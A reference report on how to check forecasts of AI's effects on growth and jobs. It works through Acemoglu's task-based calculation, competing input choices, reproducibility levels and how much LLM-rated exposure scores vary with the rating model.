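# Checking forecasts of AI's economic impact: disclosure, reproducibility and minimum reporting standards

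## What do forecasts of AI's economic effect claim, and what does it mean to check one?

A forecast of AI's economic effect is an estimate of how artificial intelligence will change output, productivity or employment. Consultancies, banks, AI companies, think tanks, academics and international bodies all publish them, and each forecast tends to become known by one headline figure, such as a sum added to GDP or a number of jobs. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen growth forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. Their estimates of how much AI will add range from 0.07% a year, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30% a year, from a model by the research group Epoch, though the model's lead author does not personally expect 30% in the United States in the next ten years.

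Job forecasts also differ in direction. In late November 2026 the bank JPMorgan estimated that AI could displace 24 million jobs worldwide in five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI May Threaten 24 Million Global Jobs In Five Years* (2026). Six days later, Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) reported the World Economic Forum's projection of a gain of 89 million jobs. Both forecasts could come true, since displaced workers can find other work and total employment can grow while some occupations shrink.

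Some of the spread between forecasts reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from comparing numbers that measure different things.

### Five kinds of claim

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or do. Most exposure scores come from human or AI raters who apply a written rubric to the tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The best-known scores, from a team led by OpenAI in 2023, count a task as exposed if a language-model tool would at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. By this definition, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call exposure scores "signals, not forecasts".

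Researchers can measure the time saved on a task in a workplace. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose forecast is on Cunningham's list, cite employees whose productivity gain from using an AI assistant was 14% in the first month and settled at about 25% after three months. A 25% gain means each piece of work takes a fifth less time.

An estimate of potential value gives what AI could be worth if firms adopted it as the estimate assumes, but does not predict that they will. *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey study (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), puts this value at about $2.9 trillion a year for the United States in a midpoint scenario for 2030.

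A forecast of growth or productivity gives the size of an effect and a date. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, which is the baseline. Other forecasts concern total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Forecasts also differ in their units. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, set the Penn Wharton figure beside one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The 1.5% is a total for the decade, whereas 1.3 points a year compounds to about 14% over ten years.

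Forecasters of job losses also have to state who stops being employed, and whether they subtract new jobs from the losses. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from a research group at Tufts University, estimates that 9.3 million US jobs are at risk within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. The researchers deliberately left out new jobs, so this is a gross loss. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate a different quantity, the 11 million US workers who may have to change jobs in an economy that could still add more jobs than it loses. The Tufts estimate is also far below the nearly 100 million jobs in a Senate staff report, which Rowe (2025) covered in *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade*.

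A hypothetical office makes the differences between the five easier to see. It employs 100 bookkeepers, who each work 40 hours a week. An AI tool could do half of their tasks, which take up half of their time, twice as fast. Their exposure is 50%. The time saved on those tasks is also 50%, which is 10 hours of each person's week. If every bookkeeper used the tool at every opportunity, the office would save 1,000 hours a week. At $30 an hour and 50 working weeks a year, the potential value is $1.5 million a year.

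Now suppose that three years later only 40 of the 100 bookkeepers use the tool. The office saves 400 of its 4,000 weekly hours, so the same staff can do about 11% more work. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of the town's economy, the town's output rises by roughly 0.1%. If the amount of work stays the same, the office needs only 90 bookkeepers and ten lose their jobs. If lower fees bring in 20% more work, it needs 108 and hires eight. Getting from the initial 50% to any of these later numbers requires additional facts about adoption, prices and demand. The 2026 paper *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* warns more generally that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor more displacement.

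People often substitute one kind of claim for another. Smith (2025) wrote in the headline of *MIT report*, published in Fortune, that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". The number came from the Iceberg Index, a simulation of the US labour market by MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In the FAQ for MIT's *The Iceberg Index*, the developers explain that a score of 12% means that AI overlaps with skills that account for 12% of an occupation's wage value, "not 12% of jobs", and that the index does not estimate job loss. Smith gave a similar caveat later in the article, but also wrote that the figure reflects economic feasibility, whereas the developers say they do not model economic incentives.

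Economists also turn conditional estimates with no start date into dated forecasts. In a 2024 column for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu wrote that Goldman Sachs predicts a 7% boost to global GDP "over the next decade". In the extracts Cunningham gives from the bank's 2023 report, Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI "could eventually" have this effect, and counted the ten years from when adoption becomes widespread.

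Scenarios have a similar problem. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, put the extreme path in the headline and attributed it to the company, although the paper carries a note that its views are the economists' own. The 32% is also easy to misread because it is measured against a baseline without AI, not against current GDP. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, charted US GDP in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion on the modest path, $36.34 trillion on the substantial path and $44.44 trillion on the extreme path. The extreme path therefore ends 32% above the baseline, but 43% above GDP in January 2026.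 The modest path ends less than 2% above the baseline.

### Who makes the figures, and what they get from them

Consultancies write for companies that buy advice, and a large estimate of AI's potential value also advertises their help in achieving it. Not every consultancy study is a commissioned report, meaning one paid for by someone with an interest in the result. The McKinsey Global Institute, which produced the $2.9 trillion estimate, says that McKinsey's partners fund all of its work and that no outside business or government commissions any, although those partners sell advice on AI.

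Banks write for investors who want to know which firms will gain, and their research brings in clients and attention. AI companies need to persuade investors and deal with governments. High growth forecasts support the case for spending on AI, and forecasts of large job losses can make a company look candid or its product look powerful. Academics gain publications and citations. Think tanks and research institutes need funding and an audience. Karger and colleagues, for example, several of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, had a grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) write for their member governments, and forecasts help them stay relevant to those governments' decisions.

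A forecaster's interest in the result is a reason to examine the assumptions, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. For example, in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is not far from the 0.07 estimated by Acemoglu, the best-known sceptic in the field.

### Open, reproducible, robust, accurate

Disclosure is what a publisher makes public about a forecast: its method, inputs, data and code, and the funding and interests behind it. A forecast is auditable if the disclosure lets an outsider check whether the headline figure follows from the stated inputs. It is reproducible if an outsider with the same data and method gets the same result, and robust if the result survives reasonable changes in method, data or rater. It is accurate if the outcome matches the forecast.

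This report uses "reproducible" as defined in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The committee that wrote it found that scientific fields used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways, so it chose definitions meant to fit all of them. It defined reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and steps, and replicability as getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data.

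The distinction matters for AI forecasts because agreement between two of them can be mistaken for replication. Cunningham's notes show that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed an AI boost of 1.5 percentage points a year based partly on Goldman Sachs's estimate, so its result cannot confirm Goldman's. Similarly, an IMF study of Europe used Acemoglu's framework and two of its main numbers.

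Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, distinguish rerunning the original code from "recreate reproducibility", in which an outsider rebuilds the analysis from the written description because the code, the processed data or both are missing. When a forecast comes as a PDF with a method note, rebuilding is usually the only option. They use "robustness" for whether a result holds under other plausible analytical choices on the same data.

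Whether a forecast is accurate is a separate question from whether others can reproduce it. The arithmetic in a public spreadsheet can be correct even when the assumptions are bad, and a banker's undocumented guess can turn out to be right.

### Three ways to check a forecast

An outsider can sometimes redo the arithmetic behind a forecast. Acemoglu's estimate is the product of four numbers, listed in MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Exposed tasks make up 20% of GDP, 23% of those are profitable to automate, the average cost saving is 27%, and labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure, is 53.5%. Multiplying them gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, which matches the stated estimate. (The April 2024 working paper had 0.71%, so the version matters.) Some news items also give enough figures for a partial check. Deccan Chronicle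 reports that JPMorgan's forecast of 24 million displaced jobs equals about 1.3% of the world's knowledge workers each year for five years. If the losses are even, that implies some 370 million knowledge workers, which anyone can compare with labour statistics. The arithmetic cannot settle what "displace" means. The bank thinks AI is more likely to change roles than to eliminate whole jobs, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Displace 24 Million Knowledge-Worker Jobs Worldwide In 5 Years* (2026).

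An outsider can also vary the inputs. Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8% over ten years, about ten times his estimate. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all raise the estimate, and they multiply. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about the inputs. A reader can see this only because both papers state them.

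The remaining way to check a forecast is to wait and compare it with what happened. This is the only direct test of accuracy, and it is not yet possible for most AI forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small effects so far on both jobs and aggregate productivity. That counts against forecasts of quick results, but it does not refute a forecast for 2035, let alone one whose period begins at "widespread adoption". Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect the US to lose around 10 million jobs to AI by 2050 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. If progress is slower, it will never be possible to check that number against what happened.

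A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons, because it combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how fast firms will adopt it. A later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) records that in October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, had arrived sooner than expected, but maintained that its adoption in production remained slow. If his low estimate holds up, it may be because errors in the two guesses offset each other.

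### Five checking levels

In *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis*, Brodeur, Sung and colleagues (2025) score reproducibility from 1, where an outsider can reproduce nothing because there is no data or code, to 10, where the results come out correctly from the raw data. Their scale suits academic papers but is too coarse at the bottom for forecasts, where it matters a great deal whether a forecaster publishes only a number or a full list of assumptions. The levels below are this reference's own working scale, not an established standard.

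| Level | What outsiders have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The figure only | Quote it |
| 1 | The method in words | Judge whether the approach makes sense |
| 2 | Inputs and assumptions | Redo the arithmetic and vary the inputs |
| 3 | Data and code | Rerun the analysis and test where the inputs came from |
| 4 | An outsider's published rerun | See how the check came out |

A hypothetical consultancy report forecasts that by 2032 AI will add $40 billion a year to a country's $1 trillion economy. A press release that gives only this forecast is at level 0. The full report reaches level 1 because it explains that analysts multiplied the exposed share of the economy by the expected adoption rate and the average cost saving. It goes no higher because it gives the exposed share (40%) and the saving (25%) but not the adoption rate. A reader can work out that the rate must be 40%, but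 this doesn't check the forecast, because every headline figure up to $100 billion corresponds to some possible adoption rate.

If the consultancy prints the adoption rate, the report's estimate moves to level 2. If it also posts the task ratings and the code, the estimate moves to level 3. The estimate reaches level 4 when a university team reruns the work and publishes the result, even if the team calculates $15 billion. Levels apply to figures, not publishers, so the same report may also contain a level 0 job count taken from a client survey that nobody outside the consultancy has seen.

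## How is a headline figure for growth or jobs calculated?

Most published growth forecasts multiply a few shares together, as the hypothetical consultancy did to get its $40 billion. The productivity economists Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and say that most studies use it. Goldman Sachs used it for its 2023 estimate. Other forecasters add up the value of separate business uses of AI, as McKinsey did, or run a model of the whole economy with and without AI, as PwC did.

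### The three constructions

A task chain starts with a list of tasks, usually from O\*NET. The forecaster marks the tasks that AI could speed up or do and weights them by what workers earn for them, which gives the exposed share of the economy. The forecaster then multiplies that share by the fraction of those tasks that would be worth handing to AI after the cost of buying the software and fitting it into firms' work, and by the cost saving on each task. The result is the saving as a share of the whole economy's costs.

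Averaging over tasks can mislead. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, makes this point about both high and low forecasts, using the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. For the same reason, *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) warns that AI may affect two occupations quite differently even if they have the same average exposure.

Job forecasts often start from the same list, but the forecaster counts workers instead of wages and needs a rule for when a partly exposed job counts as lost. Goldman Sachs treated a job as likely to be replaced if AI could do at least half of its tasks. The 100 bookkeepers in the earlier example have an exposure of exactly 50%, so all 100 jobs count as lost under this rule, but none would if their exposure were 49%.

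In a sum over use cases, analysts list things that companies could do with AI, estimate what each is worth a year in lower costs or higher sales, and add up the results. Suppose a supermarket chain could save $10 million on customer service and $20 million on spoiled stock, and could earn $30 million more through better advertising. The total is $60 million, or $3 billion for 50 similar chains. But if the advertising mostly draws shoppers from rival chains, much of the $30 million disappears once all 50 do it. Analysts may also double-count if two uses save the same hour of an employee's week. The sum doesn't include when the gains would happen, so on its own it is an estimate of potential value, not a forecast.

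Whole-economy models consist of equations for how industries buy from one another, how households spend and how firms invest. Economists run the model once along the baseline and once with AI raising productivity, and the difference in GDP is the headline figure. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, combines this method with the task chain. It estimates each industry's gain from exposure, adoption and task-level savings, then puts the gains into the model. In the model, cheaper software also lowers costs for the industries that buy it, but industries that gain little from AI come to make up more of the economy and pull average growth down, which economists call the Baumol effect. The main estimates are 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) models 65 US industries and estimates up to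 0.9 points.

Someone still has to supply these models with the effect of AI. According to Cunningham's extracts, the Bank for International Settlements assumed an effect of 1.5 points a year and got GDP almost 30% higher after ten years. Compounding 1.5 points a year gives only 16%, and the rest comes from investment and links between industries in the model. The result also depends heavily on the assumed speed of adoption. A policy brief from SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, describes the OECD's estimates for the G7 countries under slow, medium and fast adoption. In less exposed countries such as Italy and Japan, the gain in labour productivity ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 points a year.

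### Acemoglu's calculation

The task chain is easiest to follow in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), which lists every input and its source. The first step is to apply Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if an activity makes up 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. Workers and money also move between activities in response, but after a small improvement these moves add almost nothing, because prices in a competitive economy already reflect what each activity is worth. The theorem assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output) and small changes.

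For AI, this gives:

TFP gain = share of GDP affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu splits each of the two terms into two inputs.

Acemoglu calculated an **exposed share** of 20%. He used ratings from the OpenAI-led team behind the best-known exposure scores. GPT-4 had rated how much of each O\*NET task AI could do, in steps of 25%. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if its rating was above 50%, and weighted occupations by their total wages.

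The **share worth automating, 23%,** comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. They estimated that AI would be cheaper than workers for that share of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu had no other source, so he applied the number to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming, which he calls "not an innocuous step".

The **27% labour cost saving** is the average from two studies of early AI tools. Noy and Zhang gave white-collar workers short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant sped up work at a customer service firm by 14%. Acemoglu left out an experiment in which programmers finished 55.8% faster, because the task suited the tool unusually well. Including it would raise his final result to 0.89%.

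The saving applies only to wages, so he multiplied it by 53.5%, labour's share of costs in the industries where the exposed tasks are.

The arithmetic is then:

- 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, so AI affects 4.6% of GDP
- 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, so it cuts the cost of that work by 14.4%
- 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, so TFP is 0.66% higher after ten years

Spread over ten years, 0.66% is 0.066% a year, though the article prints 0.064%. The April 2024 working paper gives 0.71% instead of 0.66%, almost entirely because it uses a labour share of 57% rather than 53.5%.

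Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is probably too high because both experiments used tasks with a clear measure of success, and AI has less to learn from in tasks without one, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. He classified about 27% of exposed tasks as hard in this sense and assumed a saving of 7% on them, half the customer service figure. The 7% is a guess, as he more or less admits, and it lowers the total to 0.53%. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gave his estimate as roughly 0.55%.

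GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when productivity improves. If capital grows in proportion, the 0.66% gain in TFP becomes a 1.16% gain in GDP, or 1.56% with a fuller model of investment. Readers can therefore take a figure anywhere between 0.53% and 1.56% from the same article, depending on the quantity and the assumptions. Shorter versions also omit some of the inputs. In his Fortune (2024) column, Acemoglu gave only the 4.6% and a gain of about 14%, so readers could not see that the 4.6% depends on a study of computer vision.

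His upper bound of 0.66% applies only to the effects he counts, which exclude faster scientific research, useful new tasks, and further improvement in work that machines already do. The last omission could matter a lot. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms switch from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes later because the machines keep improving faster than people do. His estimate excludes that later gain because it fixes the saving at 27%, the level found in early experiments.

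### Changing one input at a time

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put their own values into the same formula. The table starts from Acemoglu's published inputs and replaces one at a time.

| Input replaced | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years | Compared with 0.66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% | 1 |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 1.99% | 3.0 times |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.44% | 2.2 times |
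| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.98% | 1.5 times |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% | 1.1 times |
| All four | | | 6.84% | 10.3 times |

The exposed share matters most. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study that rates the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. That study does not measure the exposed share of GDP, but they assume it is similar to the share the study does measure.

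Both papers rely on Svanberg and colleagues for the share worth automating, but they interpret the 23% figure differently. Acemoglu treats it as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years. Aghion and Bunel treat it as the share at current costs, and object that keeping it fixed means assuming AI gets no cheaper for a decade. They use 50%, assuming that computing costs fall by 22% a year. Acemoglu knew of such scenarios but left them out of his main estimate, partly because firms also have to pay for programming and data. Aghion and Bunel seem right that 23% is too low for a ten-year forecast, but cheaper computing alone may not raise the share to 50%.

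The 40% saving comes from including the programming experiment and using the customer service workers' later gain of about 25% instead of the 14%.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range for three of the inputs. Setting any one of them to the top of its range raises Acemoglu's estimated gain to at most 2.4% over ten years. Setting all three to the top raises it to 12.4%.

A second method uses no data on AI. If AI matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth rises by 1.3 percentage points, and if it matches digital technology in the United States around 2000, by 0.8 points. Readers have no inputs to vary, so they can only accept or reject the comparison.

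### Slips that change a figure but not the evidence

Acemoglu's main result is a gain of 0.66% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68 percentage points a year, so the two are much further apart than the numbers suggest. The four inputs in Aghion and Bunel's printed equation multiply to 0.068, or 6.8% over the decade, and the "× 10" at the end converts that to 0.68 points a year. It is easy to misread the "× 10" as turning an annual gain into a ten-year total. The annual figure also depends on the time horizon. According to Cunningham, the IMF's study of Europe used Acemoglu's 23% and 27% over five years instead of ten. Spreading the same total over half the time doubles the annual figure.

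The figure reported for a forecast can also change when other people list it. Haskel and Corrado give Acemoglu's estimate as 0.12 points a year, which is legitimate because they list labour productivity, and his 1.16% for GDP works out at the same rate. They put McKinsey's 2023 estimate at 3.5 points, while Cunningham lists it as 0.1 to 0.6. The higher figure appears to include other automation technologies as well as generative AI. It is harder to explain why *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a table published by the investment firm Apollo, gives Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year. Their paper gives 0.68, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24.

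Time saved is also easy to confuse with extra output. Halving the time a task takes raises output by 100%, not 50%, but the difference hardly matters for small effects. If the customer service workers' 14% is extra output, the time saved is about 12%, and Acemoglu's result falls only from 0.66% to 0.64%.

For large effects it matters a great deal, as in the estimate by Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks, some alone and some with one of thirteen AI models. Those with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, which mostly reflects speed because the pay per task was fixed. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%. Projected to the middle of the coming decade, this gives an output gain of 175%. Merali put that number into Acemoglu's formula and got a productivity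 gain of about 20% over ten years:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

But the formula uses a cost saving, and no firm can save 175% of its costs. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% of the time to do the same work, so the saving is 64%, and the result falls to about 7%. Merali also dropped the share worth automating, on the grounds that running AI costs very little compared with professional wages. Restoring Acemoglu's figure of 23% for that share lowers the gain to 1.7%. Because Merali printed the calculation, readers can see that dropping the 23% was a defensible judgement, while using 175% was a mistake about units.

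The usual mistake with jobs figures is to report a gross loss as a net one. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) estimates losses and gains separately, using automation patents as its main measure of exposure. Its baseline estimate is a change of −9.39 for incumbents and +5.94 for work that originated later, or −3.46 in total. Quoting only the first number would overstate the net loss almost threefold. The standard errors are 6.57, 7.17 and 9.77, so none of the three estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The example shows how far gross and net figures can differ, but it is weak evidence about the size of either.

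### Do economists and AI insiders disagree about AI or about economics?

In his late-2025 compilation, Cunningham found that most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5% a year to growth, while most people who work in or close to the AI industry expect 3 to 30%. He concluded that the two groups differ mainly over how capable AI will become. The range of forecasts was no narrower in May 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

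The table above doesn't show this pattern among economists. The largest part of the tenfold gap comes from measuring exposure to roughly the same generation of AI in two different ways. Only the share worth automating depends on expectations about future technology, and those concern its price more than its abilities.

The estimate from a task chain also has an upper limit. If AI could do every task in the economy at no cost, the first three inputs would all be 100%, and Acemoglu's formula would give 53.5% over ten years, or 4.4% a year. Hulten's theorem does not hold for such a large change, and a more exact calculation, in which the same output costs 53.5% less to produce, gives about 8% a year. Assuming more capable AI can therefore raise the estimate from the economists' range into the lower part of the insiders' range, but not to 30%.

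The 30% headline figure comes from a different kind of model. In Epoch's model, investment in computing can exceed a tenth of world GDP and produces more capable AI, which then funds more computing. Epoch's researchers write that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Aghion and Bunel's main estimate also has AI affecting 30% of tasks (60% × 50%), but gives 0.68 points. Part of the gap comes from assumptions about capability, since Epoch assumes AI fully automates those tasks and Aghion and Bunel assume a saving of 40%. The rest comes from the economic model, because Aghion and Bunel's formula would give only 17% over ten years even if AI did those tasks for free.

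Some evidence also supports Cunningham's explanation. Korinek and colleagues use one model for all their scenarios, and faster progress in AI capabilities raises growth from less than half a percentage point above normal to 15% a year. Other evidence points against it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline for annual growth over the next 10 to 15 years and more than 10% extremely unlikely. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues also disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham's explanation probably accounts for much of the difference between forecasts of 0.1% and about 5%. Above that, the choice of economic model matters at least as much.

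### Replacing the inputs with values for 2026

Acemoglu's 27% is based on AI tools from about 2023, and anyone who thinks it is out of date can replace it. In Merali's experiment, the 81% gain in speed amounts to a time saving of 45%. One more year of progress at 8% raises the saving to 49%, a rough value for the models of 2026. Replacing 27% with 49% and keeping Acemoglu's other inputs raises the ten-year TFP gain from 0.66% to 1.2%. If half of the exposed tasks are worth automating, as Aghion and Bunel assume, the gain is 2.6%. Using their exposed share of 60% as well raises it to 7.9%.

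The 49% could be too low or too high. Merali's participants used a chat window with few tools, and the gains on tasks that required several steps with outside software were too small to tell apart from zero. Systems that can use such software themselves may save much more time. But the tasks took less than an hour, and savings on short, self-contained tasks may not carry over to projects that last for weeks.

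Some estimates of the saving are much larger. *AI Economics* compares Acemoglu's inputs, which it expresses as speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.6 times, with speed-ups of 9 to 12 times in Anthropic's economic index of January 2026. The index's figures lead to a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, but they don't exclude tasks where using AI isn't worth the cost. A tenfold speed-up saves 90% of the time. In Acemoglu's formula, with nothing else changed, that gives a gain of 2.2% over ten years. AI that did the work instantly and for free would give only 2.5%, because it would still affect just 4.6% of GDP.

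Better AI therefore has a large effect on this forecast only if it also raises the exposed share or the share worth automating. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. That is weak evidence of how much of the exposed work will be worth automating by 2034. The exposed share depends on what human or AI raters think AI can do, rather than on an experiment that could be updated.

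## How much do exposure scores depend on who or what does the scoring?

The exposed share accounts for the largest part of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's, and it depends on raters' judgement. Raters usually follow the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the source of the best-known scores. Lund and colleagues describe these scores as a central input to the debate about the future of work.

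### The 2023 rubric

A rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The rater then asks whether the model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task goes into one of four classes:

- E0: the time does not halve, or the quality drops
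- E1: a chat window such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time
- E2: the chat window is not enough, but software built on the model could halve the time
- E3: the worker would also need a system that can read and create images

E1 tasks score 1 and E0 tasks score 0. Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 and scored both ½, because someone first has to invest in additional software. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

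The rubric's examples include a task done by allergists, prescribing medication such as antihistamines. A chatbot can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription and notes, but a doctor has to make the final decision, so Eloundou and colleagues labelled the task E2, which scores ½. A careful rater could also defend a score of 1 (E1), because writing prescriptions and notes needs only a chat window. The rater could defend a score of 0 if examining the patient takes most of the time, because no software will then halve the total time.

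An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with the tasks that O\*NET calls core counting double. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which one is E1, four are E2 and five are E0. Its exposure is 10% if only E1 counts, 30% if E2 counts half and 50% if E2 counts in full. The human raters' labels give similar averages of 14%, 30% and 46%. The finding that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed uses the half weight.

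Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 apply the rubric. The people had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew the technology well, but they mostly did not know which occupations the activities belonged to. They and GPT-4 chose the same label 65.6% of the time. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, meaning that a chatbot could speed it up, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, since each put about 15% of tasks in E1. The correlation was only 0.22. People and GPT-4 therefore agreed on how many tasks were E1, but much less on which ones. The scores for whole occupations match better because disagreements about single tasks partly cancel out.

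### The same rubric with newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but if a newer model applies the rubric instead, the scores depend heavily on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three frontier models. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, and their agreement on labels was as low as 57%. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, identify the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and report that the means ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

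The choice of model affects the number of jobs counted as highly exposed even more. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

Acemoglu's exposed share of 20% comes from a separate set of ratings, but his formula shows how much such a spread can change a growth forecast. Changing only the rater moves the exposed share from 14% to 51%, which raises the ten-year TFP gain from 0.5% to 1.7%.

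Yin and colleagues also used the scores to estimate AI's effects on the labour market with difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time between more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on which model had done the rating. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative estimate, while another's gave a positive estimate that was not significant. In an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes this as one model predicting employment losses and another predicting gains. That overstates the difference, because an insignificant positive estimate is compatible with no effect. Still, the choice of model could determine whether an economist reported losses in exposed counties or no clear effect.

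The opinion piece also describes 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", but these figures are the range of mean exposure. A reader who relied on this description would compare them with the wrong figures elsewhere.

### Credit for software that does not exist yet

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a new index to find out how much the design of the rating matters. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET. They also updated the rubric to assume a worker in 2026 whose chatbot can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software, but has no special connection to the employer's internal systems.

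The researchers then varied two things. In one run, the models saw only the rubric, the occupation and the task. In the other, they also received context, which consisted of news and research passages about the task, six facts about the workplace, and an instruction to split the task into steps and label it by the step that dominates its time. Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven ratings either as a plain average or with weights fitted to records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. (Such records are not neutral either. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that changing only the platform changed an employment estimate 1.9-fold.)

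With neither context nor fitting, 69.0 million US workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. Fitting alone lowers this to 49.9 million, context alone to 39.0 million, and both together to 30.1 million. The lowest estimate is not necessarily the best, because only 7.6% of the tasks show any Claude use. The fitting procedure therefore favours whichever model gives the lowest scores, and one model that gave low scores received half of the total weight.

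Context can also change the score of a single occupation. Between the 2023 scores and the version with both context and fitting, exposure falls from 48% to 5% for general paediatricians and from 96% to 21% for court reporters, but rises from 53% to 86% for paralegals. These differences combine the effects of new models, a new rubric and new instructions, so they do not show how much AI itself has changed.

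The largest differences came from changing the weight on E2 and E3 tasks, which Eloundou and colleagues had set at ½. Mouchel and colleagues varied only this weight and kept every label the same. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 0.5. Both sets of new ratings include context.

| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 scores | New ratings, plain average | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
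|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| ¼ | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| ¾ | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

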